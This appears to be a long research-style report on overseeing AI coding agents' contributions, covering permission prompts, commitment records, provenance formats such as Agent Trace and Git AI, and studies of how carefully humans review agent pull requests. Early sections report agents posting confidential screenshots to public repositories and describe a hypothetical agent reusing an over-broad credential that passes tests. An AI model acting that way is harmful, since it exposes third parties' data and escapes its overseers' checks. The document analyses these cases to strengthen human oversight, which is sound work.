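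People who have to approve requests all day also stop reading them. Claude Code asks permission before it runs a command and offers the answer "Yes, and don't ask again". It then saves the command in a settings file, along with any password the command contains. The security company Apiiro found more than 100,000 of these files public on GitHub, exposing 2,539 secrets, according to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub*. The leaks are partly due to how the tool stores commands, and they don't show how often people approve something harmful. But they suggest that a project should ask for approval rarely, and mainly for actions that it can't undo.

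Agents can also do harm while using only the access they have. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (2026) describes agents that had to show reviewers that a fix worked. They couldn't attach screenshots from the command line, so some posted the images in public repositories. At one manufacturer, the screenshots showed a utility company's billing records. The agents were trying to do what people had asked, and nobody had attacked them. In 93% of cases, the images were in repositories under employees' own usernames, so giving agents separate accounts that couldn't create public repositories would probably have prevented most of the leaks.

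Tighter permissions don't prevent harmful changes that an agent can make with the access its job requires. For example, an agent that has to edit a calendar's date code can also break it.

### Commitments that only people can change

*Position* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical harmful change that permissions and tests would both miss. A company decides that its agents may use only the access their current task requires. It temporarily lets a few named connectors (pieces of code that link to other services) keep using an older, much broader credential. Several releases later, a coding agent working from an outdated branch writes a new connector that uses the old credential. The connector works, and the tests pass because they run against a stand-in that authorizes everything. A reviewer who doesn't remember the earlier decision could easily approve the change. Wang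 and colleagues call this "authority drift".

Their remedy is to keep such decisions in a separate record with its own version history. They describe the state of a project at version $t$ as

$$S^t = (I^t, C^t, A^t, E^t),$$

where $I$ is what people want, $C$ is the record of what they have committed to, $A$ is the code and other working files, and $E$ is the evidence, such as test results. Agents can propose changes to $C$, but only an authorized person can accept them. When an agent changes $A$, the system works out what the change implies for $C$ and looks for conflicts. If it can't tell, it holds the change by default. The evidence stays tied to the version it came from, so an old test result can't vouch for new code.

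Suppose Berg and Ruiz record a commitment that the calendar will never send users' entries to an outside server. They ask the coding agent to make search faster, and it connects the calendar to an online search service. The agent edited only files it was allowed to edit, and every test passes. But the change conflicts with the commitment, so a person must reject it, send it back, allow a temporary exception, or openly change the commitment.

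Wang and colleagues would use this process only for changes with wide consequences, such as those affecting an interface other software relies on or a rule about who may do what. Other edits would go through ordinary review. This seems sensible, but someone or something still has to recognize which changes have wide consequences.

There is little evidence yet that the record improves decisions. Ten experienced researchers and developers tried a prototype for three days and reported that they understood agents' changes more clearly and quickly. The same ten then reviewed two cases in each of three formats. With plain excerpts from the sources, 18 of 20 answers were fully correct, compared with 20 of 20 in each structured format. The two imperfect answers came from one participant who had read a label differently, and nobody proposed approving an unsafe change. Wang and colleagues acknowledge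 that harder cases are needed to tell the formats apart.

The record also protects only what people have written down, and they have to keep it current. If Berg and Ruiz later decide to offer online search but forget to update their commitment, the system will delay the change they asked for.

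## The view that the origin of every change should be recorded

Berg and Ruiz's record of commitments preserves what people have decided. Supporters of provenance want projects to also record where every change came from.

Suppose a user finds in June that the calendar shows some meetings an hour late. Berg traces the bug to a line that the coding agent wrote in March after misreading the format of a time zone file. The agent may have made the same mistake elsewhere in that session. If the project records which session produced each line, Berg can check just the other lines from that session, perhaps 60, instead of everything the agent wrote that spring.

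The same argument applies to review and licensing. A maintainer who learns that one model is bad at date arithmetic can read its date code more carefully, but only if they know which code the model wrote. If a stranger complains that the calendar contains a function from their program, the maintainers need to know whether to question a contributor or look up an agent's session.

Git, the version-control software that most projects use, has a command called blame, which shows who last changed each line and in which commit. But Thoughtworks (2026), a technology consultancy, points out that blame can't show whether the change came from a human, an AI or both.

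### Four kinds of record

| Record | Who writes it | What it proves | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line in the commit message | The contributor or their agent | Somebody claimed that a tool helped with the commit | People leave it out, and it covers the whole commit |
| Disclosure in the pull request | The contributor | The same claim, often with an explanation | It stays on the hosting site after the merge |
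| Line-level attribution | The agent's software | An agent reported writing these lines | Some tools don't report, and later edits can break the link |
| Signed attestation | The hosting platform | Which account made the change, when, and under which rules | The platform may not know what was using the account |

The kernel's former Assisted-by line was a record of the first kind. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) shows how far such lines can undercount AI's work. In that project, language models translated a difficult mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check. They produced all 2,778 commits, but 1,990 of those carry a human's account name and no mention of an agent, so anyone who relied on the commit data would have put AI's share at 28%. The omission seems to have been unintentional. In the early days, agents ran on people's own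 computers and committed under whatever name Git had on file.

In *Identity-Attributed Git Commits via Tier-Structured Trailers*, Morrison proposes separate lines in the commit message for the person, any bots and any AI tools, with an optional cryptographic signature. A signature makes it hard for others to alter the lines unnoticed, but the signer can still leave out the AI tool.

A disclosure in the pull request proves no more than a commit line does, but reviewers see it while they are deciding, and it has room for details such as which parts the contributor rewrote. After the merge, however, copies of the repository include the commit messages but not the disclosure. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that losing a record in the ordinary course of merging leaves a "confident but incomplete history".

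Signed attestations are much harder to forge. SLSA, a set of security standards for software, describes four levels of assurance in SLSA's *Source*.

1. The project uses version control.
2. Nobody can rewrite the history, and the hosting platform issues a tamper-resistant statement about each new version as it appears.
3. The platform also enforces the project's own technical rules, such as required tests, and includes them in its statements.
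4. Two trusted people must agree to every change to a protected branch.

A user who downloads the calendar could check a signed summary that gives the commit's ID, the repository, the time of the check and the level reached. This would be good evidence that nobody had bypassed the required tests. The summary would not cover versions from before the project adopted the rules. If the maintainers switched off a rule for a day, that rule's record of continuous enforcement would have to start again.

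An attestation also contains little information about AI use. If an agent commits under Ruiz's login, the platform correctly attests that Ruiz's account made the change. SLSA leaves the format of the detailed statements to each platform, so a platform could add the agent's name, but it would need a source for that name. Giving each agent its own account, as supporters of access limits recommend, would solve much of this problem.

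### What an Agent Trace record contains

Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) proposes a common format for line-level attribution. Cursor makes a coding agent, and the other companies that back the format include Cloudflare, Vercel and Cognition, the maker of the agent Devin. A record for the leap-day fix might look like this:

```
{
  "version": "0.1",
  "id": "7c0e4c1e-52ab-4d19-9f60-3b8a1d5e2c74",
  "timestamp": "2026-03-12T14:30:00Z",
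  "vcs": {
    "type": "git",
    "revision": "b7d1e60c4a52f98301ce7746ad35b0892ef61c47"
  },
  "files": [{
    "path": "src/totals.py",
    "conversations": [{
      "url": "(link to the agent's session)",
      "contributor": {
        "type": "ai",
        "model_id": "anthropic/claude-opus-4-5-20251101"
      },
      "ranges": [{
        "start_line": 40,
        "end_line": 44,
        "content_hash": "murmur3:9f2e8a1b"
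      }]
    }]
  }]
}
```

After a version number, an ID and a time, the record has these parts:

- `vcs` identifies the commit. All line numbers refer to the files as they stood in that commit.
- `files` has an entry for each file with attributed lines.
- `conversations` groups the lines by the session that produced them, and `url` links to that session.
- `type` has four possible values. "Human" means that a person wrote the lines directly, and "ai" that a model generated them. "Mixed" covers AI output that a person edited and human code that an AI edited. "Unknown" is for lines whose origin nobody can determine.
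- `model_id` gives the model's maker and name.
- `ranges` gives the first and last line of each block. A range can name its own contributor, for example if a second agent took over partway through.
- `content_hash` is a short code computed from the text of the block. The same text gives the same code wherever it appears.

Most of this is optional. A valid record can contain little more than the claim that AI wrote lines 1 to 50 of a file. The format is also still rough. Cursor's sample records give the version as 0.1.0, which the format's rule for that field does not allow.

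Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026) argues that the link to the conversation is the most useful part, because it preserves the reasons for a change as well as its result. Linking to the conversation rather than copying it also helps keep private information out of the repository. But the conversation is usually stored on an agent vendor's servers, so the maintainers could lose it if the vendor deleted it or went out of business.

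Cursor explicitly leaves out copyright, training data and the quality of the code. The calendar's maintainers can therefore use a record to learn that Claude wrote a disputed function, but not whether Claude reproduced it from somebody else's program. Records are thus less useful for licensing than supporters of provenance might hope.

### Following one line

Suppose line 42 of `totals.py`, in the middle of the agent's block, looks up the number of days in a month. To find the line's origin, a tool uses blame to get the last commit that changed it, opens the trace for that commit, and looks for a range that contains the line. This works well until somebody changes the line again.

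Ruiz renames a variable in a line the agent wrote, and blame now points to her commit. If her editor writes traces, it should mark the line as mixed. Without traces, the line looks entirely like her own work. The agent's record still exists, but someone would have to go back another commit to find it.

Next, Berg moves the whole function into a new file, `dates.py`. Blame normally points to his commit, although Git can search for moved lines on request. Cursor included the content hash so that a tool could find moved code by looking for a block with the same hash. But the hash covers all five lines of the agent's block, so the block no longer matches after Ruiz's small edit. It would have matched if Berg had moved the function before Ruiz edited it.

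Tracing a line through a file's history can also confuse it with an identical line elsewhere in the file, as *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) acknowledges. This error can be small when people check for it. The researchers checked each apparent modification against the actual diff and had to exclude 680 lines (0.11%) that the next commit had not visibly changed.

Finally, Berg squashes the branch, which combines the agent's commit, Ruiz's edit and his own move into one commit before the merge. This commit has a new ID, but the agent's trace still refers to the ID of the agent's original commit, which no longer appears in the shared history. Cursor expects different tools to handle this in different ways and hasn't yet set a rule.

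Git AI, an open-source extension to Git, tries to repair the link. According to Git AI's *git-ai*, the extension attaches a note to each commit listing which session wrote which lines. After a squash, it works out the authorship from all the combined commits and writes one new log, and after other kinds of rewriting it replays the new commits in order to match lines to their original authors, according to Git AI. It can do this only if it knows what the repository looked like before and after the rewrite. Many maintainers squash by clicking a button on GitHub, which runs the squash on a server where they can't install the extension, so a project should test that method before relying on the notes. Git AI also lists known gaps, including `git mv`, the command for moving or renaming a file.

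### Why Git AI doesn't try to detect AI code

Each time a supported agent edits a file, the agent's software calls Git AI, which saves a checkpoint linking the new lines to the agent, model and session. Git AI's developers call detecting AI code an "anti-pattern", a common but bad solution. The agent's software can report directly which lines the agent wrote, so Git AI does not need to guess from the text. A detector also could not recover the instructions behind the code. In an example from the developers, a reader might wonder why a program didn't use a standard error-reporting library directly. The session showed that a person had told the agent that sending data must not delay the program's exit.

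Detection has improved, though. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) trained a classifier to identify which of five agents had submitted a pull request, using features such as the style of commit messages and the length of descriptions. It scored 97.2% on a measure that counts both false alarms and misses. But choosing among five agents is easier than telling a careful person's work from a model's, and the classifier labeled whole pull requests rather than lines. Contributors can also rewrite a description or change the style of a commit message.

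Even a good AI detector would wrongly flag many patches if people wrote most of them. Suppose it is right 95% of the time, and 100 of a project's 1,000 patches come from AI. It would flag 95 of those, but also 45 of the 900 that people wrote, so nearly a third of the patches it flagged would be false positives.

Self-reporting has the opposite weakness. Git AI receives no report when someone pastes code from a chatbot in a browser or uses an agent it doesn't support, so a missing record doesn't show that a person wrote the code. Agents can also change files by running scripts, and Cursor suggests comparing the files before and after to catch this. These tools seem well suited to a company that controls its employees' computers, but they can't stop an outsider from hiding the use of AI.

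Git AI is now part of OpenAI, which makes one of the agents whose work Git AI records. Its notes use an open format, so a project could move to another tool. But companies that use Git AI to compare agents may reasonably care who owns it.

### From records to required evidence

A reviewer who knows that Claude wrote lines 40 to 44 still has to decide how closely to read them. *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* proposes that each project keep a governance manifest, a file that lists how risky each part of the project is and what evidence a change to it must include. In the prototype, documentation is low risk, tests and minor settings are medium, and the program's core logic is high. Login code, dependencies, automated workflows and security settings are critical.

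Under such a manifest, the leap-day fix would count as high risk. The coding agent would read the rules, write the fix and draft an evidence package listing the affected files, the tests and their results, any known limitations or missing evidence, and the part that AI played. It would then wait for Ruiz to check the package and confirm that she takes responsibility for it. The maintainers could use another tool to compare the package with the manifest and flag problems such as an empty test report. Berg would still decide whether to merge.

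The package leaves out prompts and private reasoning to protect the contributor's privacy, but Cognition wants to keep a link to the whole conversation. Leaving them out seems a better default for volunteers, since maintainers mostly need evidence that the change works. A company investigating its own outage would probably want the conversation.

The researchers audited 50 GitHub repositories, chosen for variety, and found nothing equivalent to the manifest. More than half (58%) had instruction files for agents, but these mostly explained how to build and test the code. Only 4% of the repositories had any rule about the evidence needed for AI-assisted or high-risk changes.

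They then ran two small trials. In the first, 15 people each worked with an AI agent to review five changes. They had the manifest's materials for some changes and only ordinary materials, such as the diff, the description and the test output, for the others. Their reviews gave the risk level that the project's rules assigned in 37 of 38 cases with the manifest and 15 of 37 without it. Participants rated the usefulness of the manifest's materials 6.14 out of 7 and that of the ordinary ones 3.27.

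The first result is less impressive because the materials with the manifest showed the risk level, while reviewers with the ordinary materials had to work out a label that the project had defined elsewhere. The trial shows that people and their agents can find and use this information when a project supplies it, but it didn't measure whether they caught more defects.

In the second trial, another 15 people prepared 45 evidence packages with their agents. All 45 had the right risk level, review status and confirmation status, and 41 also passed a strict format check. Only the fields recording a person's confirmation changed between the draft and the final version. The researchers take this as a sign that agents and people kept to their separate roles. But four packages had missing fields after a person had confirmed them, so some participants may have approved packages without checking them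 carefully.

### Do labels improve decisions?

Reviewers say they treat AI-written changes differently. In the *Plausible Is Not Enough* survey of 239 practitioners, 61.1% wanted more evidence for AI-written pull requests than for human-written ones. If doubts remained at the end of a review, 43.9% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. Developers interviewed for *Choose Your Own Adventure* (2026) wanted tools to mark the AI-written parts of their own code so they could check those parts, but they disagreed about whether seeing the AI history would affect how they reviewed code.

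The most encouraging experiment is in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave 28 people, most of them students, three small Java projects containing faulty code from GitHub Copilot. The half who were told where the code came from fixed 57.7% of the bugs, while the other half fixed 44.6%. The informed group also reported more effort and seemed to search the code more. Of the 14 people who weren't told, 11 said afterwards that they hadn't realized an AI wrote the code.

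With so few people, the difference could easily be partly luck (the p-value was 0.04). Tang and colleagues also asked everyone to find and repair faults, and every piece of generated code had at least one. A label that makes people more suspicious will look good in that setting. The experiment couldn't show whether the label would also make people waste time on good code or reject it.

In *The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 developers to review a change and decide whether to accept a suggested revision to it. The study included both correct and incorrect code. The revision was labeled as written by either a human or an AI, and the surrounding code was either simple or complex. Developers accepted more wrong revisions when the code was complex. The label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions and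 didn't detectably alter the effect of complexity.

This doesn't rule out a small effect, but it is much better evidence about accepting or rejecting changes than an experiment with 28 people repairing code. Both results may be right. Tang's participants were given 20 minutes to fix each project, so extra suspicion could lead them to find more bugs. Singh and colleagues asked for a quick decision about one suggestion, which leaves less room for a label to help. If a maintainer could impose only one rule, Singh and colleagues' results favor asking for simpler code rather than labels.

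An older experiment suggests that labels can also distort decisions. Huang, Leach and colleagues (2020), in *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking*, showed 37 students real pull requests while scanning their brains. Each pull request appeared with a picture of a woman, a man or a computer, and different students saw the same code with different pictures. The students accepted 84.4% of changes labeled as a woman's, 79.7% of those labeled as a man's and 78.0% of those labeled as a machine's.

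The code was the same, so a reviewer who judged only the code would have ignored the pictures. But the result is weak evidence of prejudice against today's agents. The overall effect was small, and the gap between men and machines was under two percentage points. Participants also had only 25 seconds to read each change, and in 2020 "machine" meant an older kind of automatic repair tool.

Labels may matter less as agents write more of the code. If most of a project's pull requests involve AI, as at SwiftTerm, an "AI" label won't help maintainers decide which ones to read first. They would need something more specific, such as a record showing that one model's fixes to the encryption code often fail.

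### A test that could settle it

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests comparing equivalent changes with and without disclosure of their origin, using a team's real tools and under the pressure of its real review queue. A decisive version would randomly assign changes by both people and agents to three groups. Reviewers would see nothing about a change's origin in the first group, an accurate "human" or "AI" label in the second, and a full record with the model, lines and session in the third. The researchers would count the faulty changes that reviewers merged, the good changes they rejected, and the minutes they spent. A label would not count as a success if it only made reviewers reject more changes of every kind.

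The trial would have to be large. Suppose reviewers merge 40% of faulty changes without a label and 30% with one. The researchers would need about 350 faulty changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If one change in ten is faulty, that means 3,500 changes per group, and more if a few reviewers make most of the decisions. A company as busy as Datadog could collect those quickly, but would then have to wait months to learn which changes were faulty. Planting known faults would be faster, but the reviewers would have to agree to it beforehand and someone would have to remove the faults before release.

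Even if labels made no difference to reviewers, records could still help Berg find the agent's other time zone mistakes. A much smaller experiment could test this by giving two groups the same bug, but only one group the records, and timing how long each takes to find every copy.

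## Whether reviewers catch the errors agents make

Four of the five views depend on people reading changes. A contributor who signs off on an agent's patch is supposed to have reviewed it first. Vouch lets people submit work, but a maintainer still reads it. Limits on access usually leave final approval to a person, and a record of a change's origin helps only if someone reviews the change. Even Vercel, which automates most of the process, has a person decide whether to merge. If reviewers miss most of the errors that agents make, these arrangements are weaker than they look.

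Researchers know very little about how many errors reviewers find in agents' changes, though they know a fair amount about who the reviewers are and how much they write.

### Who looks at an agent's change

Usually only one person reviews an agent's pull request. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (Raida, 2026) covers 25,264 pull requests that Copilot, Codex and Claude Code produced in 2,361 popular repositories between May and July 2025. It reports that a single developer both reviewed the change and added commits to it in 78.9% of them, though its count of 19,488 comes to 77.1%. In another 9.8%, one person reviewed the change without editing it. Two or more people took part in only 11.3%.

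Teams don't seem to add reviewers when their agents open more pull requests. In Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents*, Raida says that small teams with more than 30 agent pull requests in the three months studied still mostly relied on one reviewer. Projects merged 81.2% of the pull requests that one person handled and 80.3% of those that several people handled.

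The merge rates don't show that a second reviewer adds nothing. A merge rate measures how often reviewers accept changes, and a careless reviewer can accept changes as often as a careful one while accepting different ones. The work also differed, since new features were the most common job for people working alone and fixes were the most common for groups.

Most of Raida's 19,488 solo reviewers can't have left a written review. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined all 33,596 pull requests in the AIDev subset that Raida drew on. Only 5,350 of them, or 15.9%, had a recorded review by a person. AI tools alone had reviewed about 23%, and the remaining 61.4% had no recorded review. Raida's count is probably higher because it also identified participants from merges and closures. Some of these people surely read the code before they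 merged it, but nobody can tell how many.

Duma and colleagues compared 9,616 agent pull requests with 5,574 human ones from the same repositories and found that people took part in reviewing similar shares, 30.1% of the agent requests and 30.8% of the human ones. But about a quarter of people's comments on agents' changes were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a failing check, compared with 1.6% of their comments on human changes. The researchers also counted remarks like "lgtm" (looks good to me) as human review, so not all of the other comments were careful criticism.

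### Why studies disagree about scrutiny

Two large studies seem to contradict each other. Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) found in *On Autopilot?* that projects are unusually quick to merge changes by people working with AI and give little feedback on them. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) analyzed 278,790 review conversations and found 11.8% more rounds of discussion in human reviews of AI-generated code than in human reviews of human-written code.

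Much of the disagreement comes from whose account the agent used. Gao and colleagues separated pull requests from bot accounts, such as Copilot's, from those that agents made through a person's account. Combining their figures for merged pull requests gives this:

| Who submitted the change | Merged pull requests | Share with no comment or review from another person | Average time to close |
|---|---|---|---|
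| Agent, from its own account | 4,751 | 1.7% | 2.4 days |
| Person working with an agent | 19,263 | 79.0% | 0.4 days |
| Person alone | 140,042 | 19.8% | 3.1 days |

Zhong and colleagues counted code as AI-generated only if an agent's account had opened the pull request. Their "AI code" therefore resembles the changes in the first row, where people comment on nearly everything. They would have counted the changes in the second row as human-written.

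Suppose Ana Ruiz asks Copilot to fix the calendar's leap-day bug and dislikes its first attempt. She comments on the faulty line, Copilot replies, and she comments again, which counts as a three-comment review of AI code. If she uses Codex instead, she can make the same complaints in a chat window, open the pull request under her own name, and merge it herself. This counts as a change nobody else reviewed, although she did about the same work.

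*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports a manual inspection of 364 merged pull requests. Feedback to the agent or edits by a reviewer appeared in 29 of the 49 from Copilot and in one of the 167 from Codex.

Zhong and colleagues also studied only conversations that somebody had started about particular lines of code, which leaves out changes that drew no such comments. Suppose people ignore 80 of 100 agent changes and leave an average of two comments on each of the others, but ignore only 20 of 100 human changes and leave an average of 1.8 comments on each of the others. The agents' changes would then have longer conversations but less than a third as much discussion overall (40 comments against 144).

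The 11.8% difference is also small, from 1.76 comments per conversation to about 1.97, and it includes the agents' own replies. One 16-turn conversation grew partly because an agent offered to open a separate pull request and then explained that it couldn't. Only 6,519 of the conversations involved people reviewing agents' code, and all came from projects that used AI reviewers heavily. The extra rounds are therefore weak evidence that people reviewed agents' code more carefully. Zhong and colleagues also found that 31% of people's opening comments on human code were questions aimed at understanding the change, compared with 17% on agents' code.

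Gao and colleagues found that when people who had no earlier code in a project worked with an agent, 87% of their merged changes drew no comment or review from anyone else, and the average merge took about four hours. They suggest that these may have been easy tasks. Some of the apparent newcomers may also have been maintainers using a second username, since the researchers did not link usernames belonging to the same person. That would help explain the fast, unreviewed merges, because a maintainer can merge their own agent's work, while few newcomers get a patch accepted that quickly without discussion.

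The most plausible reading is that the person who launched the agent often supervises it, but a second person seldom checks the result when the agent works through a developer's account. This is a problem for the rule that one person should write a change and another approve it, but less so for the kernel's rule, which asks the submitter to review the code.

### What happens when the queue grows

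The AIDev figures are more than a year old and mostly describe projects where agents were a novelty. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company whose technology chief asked engineers in June 2025 to double the number of pull requests they merged. The study ran until April 2026. By then the engineers had nearly met that target, and about 90% of the company's pull requests were labelled "AI-authored".

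The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew to 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share that AI reviewers covered rose from about 19% to 84%.

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after adopting AI tools, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. It seems that reviewers can approve more pull requests when the queue grows, but can't do much more of the reading and thinking that lead to a comment.

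Review thinned for everyone's code at this company, and people did not neglect AI's work in particular. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author and found that people were about as likely to review the ones with the AI label as the others. People wrote about 9% more comments on the labeled changes and took about 20% longer to merge them after the first review. The share of changes that engineers later reversed did not rise, which is reassuring, but that share is a crude measure of quality.

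*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar decline in AI research repositories. By June 2026, people's comments per thousand changed lines had dropped to 36% of their early-2024 level for pull requests with signs of AI use, and to 46% for the others. This is consistent with what happened at the company, but it doesn't prove that people read less carefully, because comments per line would also fall if changes got longer or if AI reviewers dealt with the small problems first.

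### What reviewers say they do

Reviewers describe themselves as much more cautious than these records suggest. *Plausible Is Not Enough* asked 239 practitioners the same questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. At the start of a review, 64.9% trusted the AI-written ones less, 24.3% trusted both equally, and 10.9% trusted the AI-written ones more. They were also more than twice as likely to say they would block a change they still had some doubts about if AI wrote it than if a person did. Only 5.5% said they would approve an AI-written change and note the doubt, compared with 19.8% for a human-written one.

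They also said they would want different evidence for a human's change than for an AI's. For a human's change, the most common answer (41.0%) was tests that cover the risky behavior. For an AI's change, 55.2% wanted to be able to reason through all the critical cases themselves. Just over half said they sometimes relied on a human author's reasoning about difficult code, but only 15.0% would rely on AI output because the tests passed. About a fifth said they would rewrite some of the AI's logic to check it, twice the share who would do so for a human's.

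This finding favors human review, but such careful review is slow. Someone who needs 30 minutes to reason through a change can check at most 16 in an eight-hour day. It is hard to see how reviewers could work this way at a company where the number of silent approvals per reviewer doubled.

The survey and the GitHub records could still both be accurate. The researchers recruited some respondents from developers who had posted review comments in projects that use agents, so people who merge without commenting are probably underrepresented. Reviewers may also run the program on their own computers, which leaves no trace on GitHub. People may apply stricter standards to a stranger's AI-written change than to one they asked an agent to make, or they may describe the review they would like to do. The records are better evidence of what happens in a typical project, since the survey measured only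 what people reported.

Greater caution also doesn't guarantee that reviewers catch more errors, because even a reviewer who is strict about doubtful changes will approve an error that raises no doubts. The question about blocking covers only cases where the reviewer has noticed something doubtful. Of the 158 respondents who explained why AI-written changes were harder to approve, 29.1% mentioned code that looks right but isn't, and 40.5% mentioned missing knowledge of the project.

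### Who pays for the extra work

In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) call the work that AI-written changes can leave to the reviewer "reviewability debt". It accumulates when a change arrives without a reason, without evidence that it works, or without anyone to look after it later. Even a correct change can carry this debt. If an outsider sends Tom Berg a correct leap-day fix with no explanation, Berg still has to work out what was wrong with the old code, find out which other files depend on it, and decide whether the new version is safe. This may take him an hour, even if the outsider spent only two minutes on the fix.

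Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners, who were willing to review AI-written changes that were small, had a clear purpose and evidence beyond passing tests, and came with a person who answered questions and would still be around after the merge. When judging newcomers, they gave more weight to how the person took part in the current review than to the person's profile. This is sensible, given how easily an agent like Kai Gritun built a profile, though an agent can also answer questions in a review.

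Newcomers may also be worse off. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of 294 repositories by Afroz and colleagues, who estimated that the merge rate for one-time contributors was 18% lower than it would otherwise have been. Some of those contributors presumably submitted good work that maintainers no longer had time to review because they didn't know the contributor.

Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* describes a Linux Foundation survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers. Respondents estimated that about a quarter of incoming pull requests were low quality or AI-generated, rising to close to a third in projects with more than 50 contributors. These figures don't measure how often agents make mistakes, because they combine good AI-assisted work with bad work by people. Large projects also reported the fastest growth in submissions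 and the most complaints about slow reviews. Their maintainers now worry most about burnout, while those of smaller projects still worry most about code quality.

About a third of the projects had a formal policy allowing AI-assisted work, and one in ten banned it. The rest had no written policy or were still working on one. Written policies were more common than Hora and Robbes found among popular GitHub projects, perhaps because people interested in the subject were more likely to answer the survey. About a quarter of maintainers had no way of checking AI-assisted code.

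Six in ten contributors said that they read AI-generated code line by line and test it fully before they submit it, and about one in five never disclose that they used AI. The six in ten may be describing their habits accurately despite maintainers' complaints, because a few careless people can submit most of the changes. If 90 careful people send one change each and ten careless people send 20 each, the careless people send 69% of the changes.

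AI helps reviewers too. Three in four maintainers use it to vet submissions, and people who use AI estimated that it cuts their review time by more than 40%. If that is right, a maintainer whose queue doubles would still spend about 20% more time on review than before. The savings were smaller on complex tasks, where about one in five developers said AI slowed them down.

The quality of contributions can improve quickly. In 2025, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer program curl, said worthless AI-written reports of security flaws were overwhelming the project. By April 2026, he said curl had "stopped getting AI slop security reports" and was receiving a growing number of very good ones, almost all made with AI's help. De Icaza saw a similar change in the patches sent to SwiftTerm.

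But curl's experience doesn't show that maintainers' workload will fall. Maintainers can close a worthless report once they recognize it, but somebody has to fix the program when a report is good. Good reports could become so numerous that they are the larger burden, although users would at least get safer software.

### Nobody has measured the detection rate

No published experiment seems to measure what share of agents' errors human reviewers catch. The closest is probably the one by Singh and colleagues. Their participants accepted more wrong revisions when the surrounding code was complex, but they judged single suggestions rather than whole pull requests.

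In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 Microsoft engineers review four pieces of code each, three of which contained planted bugs. Because they were studying bias, they reported how participants rated the code and its author, but not how many bugs participants found. An AI label made no detectable difference to the ratings. Some participants left no comments even on the faulty code, and partway through the study the researchers began to require at least one.

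Older results don't show whether reviewers catch agents' errors. In 1976, Michael Fagan reported that inspections found up to 80% of errors before testing began, according to Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues' *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026). Those inspections involved trained moderators, preparation and a meeting, which a busy project couldn't arrange for every pull request. Kamalı and colleagues also cite evidence that reviewers who have AI help find a larger number of minor problems but not of serious ones.

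AI reviewers have been tested this way more than people have. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested Claude models on plausible but wrong patches. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) proposes comparing AI reviewers by planting known faults in realistic pull requests. It also proposes matching human and agent changes by project, language, task and size. Researchers could combine these two ideas to test human reviewers.

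To test whether reviewers catch agents' errors, researchers would collect matched changes by agents and people, some containing real errors that people found only later. Real errors are better than invented ones because an invented bug may be easier to spot than one an agent makes. Only about one change in ten should be faulty, since reviewers who expect errors look harder. The reviewers should know the code but not the particular bugs, which probably means working with a company on recent, unpublished changes.

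Half the reviewers would get five changes a day and half would get 20, to show how quickly detection falls as the queue grows. The person who requested a change would review it in some cases and a colleague would in others, because the same person now so often requests and reviews an agent's work. The researchers would count the faulty changes that reviewers stopped for the right reason, the sound ones they blocked, and the minutes they spent.

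They should also run the project's tests and an AI reviewer on the same changes, to learn how many errors people catch that the automated checks miss. Suppose the checks catch 70 of 100 errors and people reading the changes catch 60. If people are just as good at finding the errors that the checks miss, they will catch 18 of the remaining 30, and 12 will get through. If people mostly notice the same obvious errors as the checks, they might catch only three of the 30, and 27 will get through. In the first case, a project has good reason to pay for a human reader on every change. In the second, its reviewers should probably spend most of their reviewing time writing better tests and limiting what agents can touch, and read closely only where a mistake would be hard to undo.

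## Whether code written by agents causes more trouble after it is merged

If reviewers miss many of the errors that agents make, those errors should cause trouble later, when people use and maintain the code. An acceptance rate doesn't measure this, and it can change for reasons that have little to do with the code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that projects merged a larger share of pull requests from Claude, Copilot and Devin in the fourth quarter of its data than in the first. It suggests that developers had become better at writing prompts and judging the results, but they might also have become less strict.

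Researchers therefore follow the code after the merge. They mostly measure four things:

- survival, or how long a line lasts before someone modifies or deletes it
- reverts, in which a project undoes the change
- corrective maintenance, meaning later edits that fix defects
- follow-up fixes, which are later pull requests that repair an earlier one

All of these are imperfect measures of quality. Ana Ruiz might rewrite a good leap-day fix because the calendar now has to support another kind of year, and a faulty function that nobody uses could stay unchanged for a decade.

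### How survival analysis works

Suppose a study follows 100 lines of code. People modify 10 of them in their first month. Another 40 entered the project late, so the study ends when they are a month old and still unmodified. People modify 5 of the remaining 50 in their second month. Counting 15 modified lines out of 100 underestimates the share modified within two months, because the study didn't follow 40 of the lines through their second month. Dropping those 40 and counting 15 out of 60 overestimates it, because it ignores that they lasted through their first month.

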